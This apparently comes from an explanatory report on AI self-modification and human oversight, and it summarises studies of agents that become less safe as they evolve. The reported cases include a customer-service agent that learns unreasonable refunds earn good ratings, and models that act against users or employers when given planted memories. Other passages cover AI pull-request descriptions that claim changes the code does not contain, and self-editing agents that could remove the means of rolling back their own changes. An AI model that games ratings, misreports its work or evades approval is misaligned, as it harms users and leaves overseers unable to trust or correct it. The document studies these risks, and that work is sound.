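A score can also rise without any cheating while something else gets worse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how safely agents behaved after training on data they had generated, storing memories, making or collecting tools, or reorganising the steps in their work.

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench three times and wrote strategies based on its attempts. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its input and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

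A second system spent 20 rounds looking for the best way to organise its work on ordinary programming exercises. It settled on writing three answers independently, then selecting one in a separate step. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to select detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most dangerous. In one case it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

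The Darwin Gödel Machine found nearly the same improvement. An accurate annotation for it might read "writes several answers and picks the best", and most advisors would readily approve the change. Sampling would not help, because the advisor would probably have written much the same text. A routine test of how the changed agent handles harmful requests could reveal the side effect.

The timing of the decline matters to anyone who hopes to monitor an AI and step in. In models that trained on their own data, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. But a customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed safe for most of the first 60 rounds, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The researchers checked this agent with only ten questions every ten rounds, so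 the exact timing is uncertain.

If a change of belief counts as self-modification, the harmful change here was the memory of a single success. Steven Byrnes worries that an AI would edit its picture of the world far too often for anyone to approve each edit, and in that case his worry already applies to fairly simple agents. An advisor could approve the memory system when the company installs it, but could hardly approve every memory.

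Shao and colleagues tried several repairs, but none fully restored the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the step that chose among answers raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. For one self-trained model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

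In another experiment, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of users or their employers in more than 60% of cases when they had misleading memories, and never without them. The researchers wrote these memories by hand to induce this behavior, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. But deleting the memories was enough to remove the problem. Restoring an old version can therefore undo most of these changes, provided someone notices the decline in time.

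The agents were bad at judging whether the code they added to themselves was safe. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69.0%, but the model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

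### Agents that can edit more of themselves

*Hyperagents* (2026), one of many successors to *Darwin Gödel Machine*, points out that the original system gets better at improving itself only because its tasks and its self-modification are both programming. If it practised writing poetry instead, better poems would not make it better at editing its own code. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and an earlier system, Gödel Agent, deal with this limit by making the procedure for modifying the agent editable too, and their improvements extend across several fields.

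It matters which code an agent can edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change how the archive of old versions was kept, and this archive stopped a bad change from spoiling the whole run. Zhang and colleagues fixed the archive and the method for choosing which versions to build on in order to save computing power, and they propose letting agents edit both in future. An agent that could rewrite the rule for keeping old versions could remove the means of undoing its own mistakes.

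Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to look beyond the next test. It guides its search by the productivity of a whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem behind this approach, which states that under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could imitate the Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value.

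Such a measure is closer than a single score to what Kosoy means by long-run value. Suppose one change raises an agent's score from 40% to 45%, but none of its descendants ever gets past 46%. Another change lowers the score to 38%, but its descendants reach 60%. Selecting by the next test score alone would favor the first change, while a good estimate for the whole line would favor the second. But the system makes this estimate by creating and testing descendants, so the method suits settings where a failed agent does no harm.

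Live-SWE-Agent, which the same survey covers, changes its own tools while working on a task. It makes and uses each change during the same task, which leaves no natural pause for a person to approve it.

### When people approve code that an AI wrote

In most AI development, a programmer asks an AI for code, the AI writes it, and somebody decides whether to merge it into the shared code. The code is usually submitted as a pull request, a set of proposed changes with a written description, which others can comment on, approve or refuse. The pull request is the closest everyday equivalent to Kosoy's annotated suggestion.

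In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The company said that no AI can yet design and build its own successor without help. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

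Anthropic reported these figures about its own product. They measure who wrote the code, not who decided what to build or how closely anyone read it. They also don't measure self-modification, because they count code that changes nothing about Claude, such as code for a billing page, together with code that helps build a successor by training or testing the next Claude.

When AI writes changes faster, it puts more pressure on the people who approve them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an AI writes it instantly, the whole job takes two hours instead of ten, and only a shorter review can speed it up further.

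*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this pressure at a business software company with several hundred engineers, using 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

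The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share automatically reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%.

The total amount of human review increased, even though the percentage of pull requests that people commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages above apply to these totals, people commented on about 39 in early 2025 and about 65 in April 2026, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

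The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had been reading the extra code as closely as before, their comments would probably have increased too. This doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment.

The evidence on quality is more reassuring. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, and reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they note that their measures could miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They studied a single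 company with generous budgets for AI tools, so results may differ at other companies.

This is a fairly good argument for lighter review of ordinary software, but a much weaker one for changes that might be traps. A count of undone changes would miss a trap because it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and was able to undo.

### Whether the description matches the code

A reviewer with twice as many pull requests to read will lean more on the descriptions. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared description and code in 23,247 pull requests that five AI coding agents had written for open-source projects. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

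$$s = 0.3\,s_{\text{scope}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{files}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{task}}$$

The first part of the score compares the length of the description with the amount of code. The second checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The third checks whether the wording fits the kind of task. The researchers flagged every pull request with a score below 0.61.

The researchers flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. To check the method, two of them read 600 pull requests and judged the match themselves. In this sample, about 74% of the flagged pull requests were real mismatches, and the method found only about 55% of the real mismatches. If the same rates hold for the whole collection, the true number is nearer 550, or 2.4%. This correction is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores rather than to be typical.

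The formula also penalizes a false claim more than an omission. An otherwise perfect description that claims new tests when no test file changed can score 0.6 and get flagged, while one that is far too short for the amount of code scores at least 0.7 and passes. The pump controller's annotation would pass easily without the sentence on skipped inspections.

Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partial or complete mismatches between descriptions and code by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was unfinished or consisted of stock phrases. The share flagged differed greatly between agents, at 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

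Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests flagged for mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. This gap may overstate how often reviewers catch bad descriptions, because Copilot produced 234 of the flagged pull requests and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Many may have been unfinished work that nobody would have merged whatever the description said. For the other four agents, the published counts give an acceptance rate of about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest, so projects refused mismatched changes more often but still accepted most of them.

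*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It uses language models to measure how similar each pull request's description is to its code change. AI-written pull requests score slightly higher than human ones, averaging 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure and 0.83 against 0.78 on another. AI agents' descriptions are therefore generally on topic, but similarity is a poor way to find the exceptions. When Gong and colleagues tried their own similarity model, only about 8% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches.

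Both studies compare descriptions with the code, not with what the code will do when it runs. They are good evidence that most descriptions are accurate in this narrow sense, but Kosoy wanted a fuller account that covers a change's safety and merit.

### The proposal beside current practice

| Practice | Who makes the change | Who approves it | Is an explanation required? | Who checks the explanation |
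|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's proposal | The AI suggests it, and it takes effect only if accepted | The advisor | Yes, of safety and merit | The advisor, with sampling meant to keep it honest |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent | A fixed test program | No, though the agent writes a proposal for itself | Nobody beforehand; researchers review the code changes |
| Agents in Shao and colleagues | The agent or its training program | Nobody, or a task score | No | Nobody |
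| Company in He and colleagues | Developers, mostly with AI tools | People, AI reviewers or both | A description is customary | People comment on about 21% |
| Open-source projects in Gong and colleagues | The AI coding agent proposes it | The project | A description is customary, but some contain only stock phrases | The project's reviewers, if they choose to |

Pull requests are the closest match to the proposal, because the AI cannot merge its change without somebody's consent. Their weak point is the explanation, since the AI chooses its own words and does not have to explain why the change is safe. The reviewer may also be another AI. When the company in the study by He and colleagues ran short of reviewers, it began to approve some changes automatically. Kosoy's scheme would face the same pressure if the AI made useful suggestions faster than the advisor could read them.

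The self-rewriting systems, by contrast, keep excellent records and can return to an old version at any time, but unlike the proposal, they make changes without prior approval. These safeguards were enough for the missing markers because the agent worked in isolation and people read the record. In a system already running a water supply, the same change could have hidden a fault until someone checked.

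### Rules about self-improvement

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that each Claude could build the next "without human involvement". It also mentions a December 2025 post in which OpenAI called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic wants a mechanism that would let laboratories in several countries slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI and verify that the others were doing the same. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who is in the lead. Such a mechanism could give people time to examine a new system, but it would not determine who must approve a particular change or what they should know about it.

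A 2024 statement comes closer to Kosoy's rule. Scientists from China and the West, meeting in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, agreed that an AI should not be able to improve itself without explicit human approval. This matches the first half of her proposal but omits the second, that the people who approve must receive an honest explanation.

The rule is also unclear about what people have to approve. Zhang and colleagues approved an experiment, and the agents then changed their own code 80 times in each main run without further approval. The Darwin Gödel Machine complied if approving the experiment is enough, but not if every change needs approval. Getting approval for every change would have been easy, because 80 changes in two weeks is about six a day, few enough for one engineer to read.
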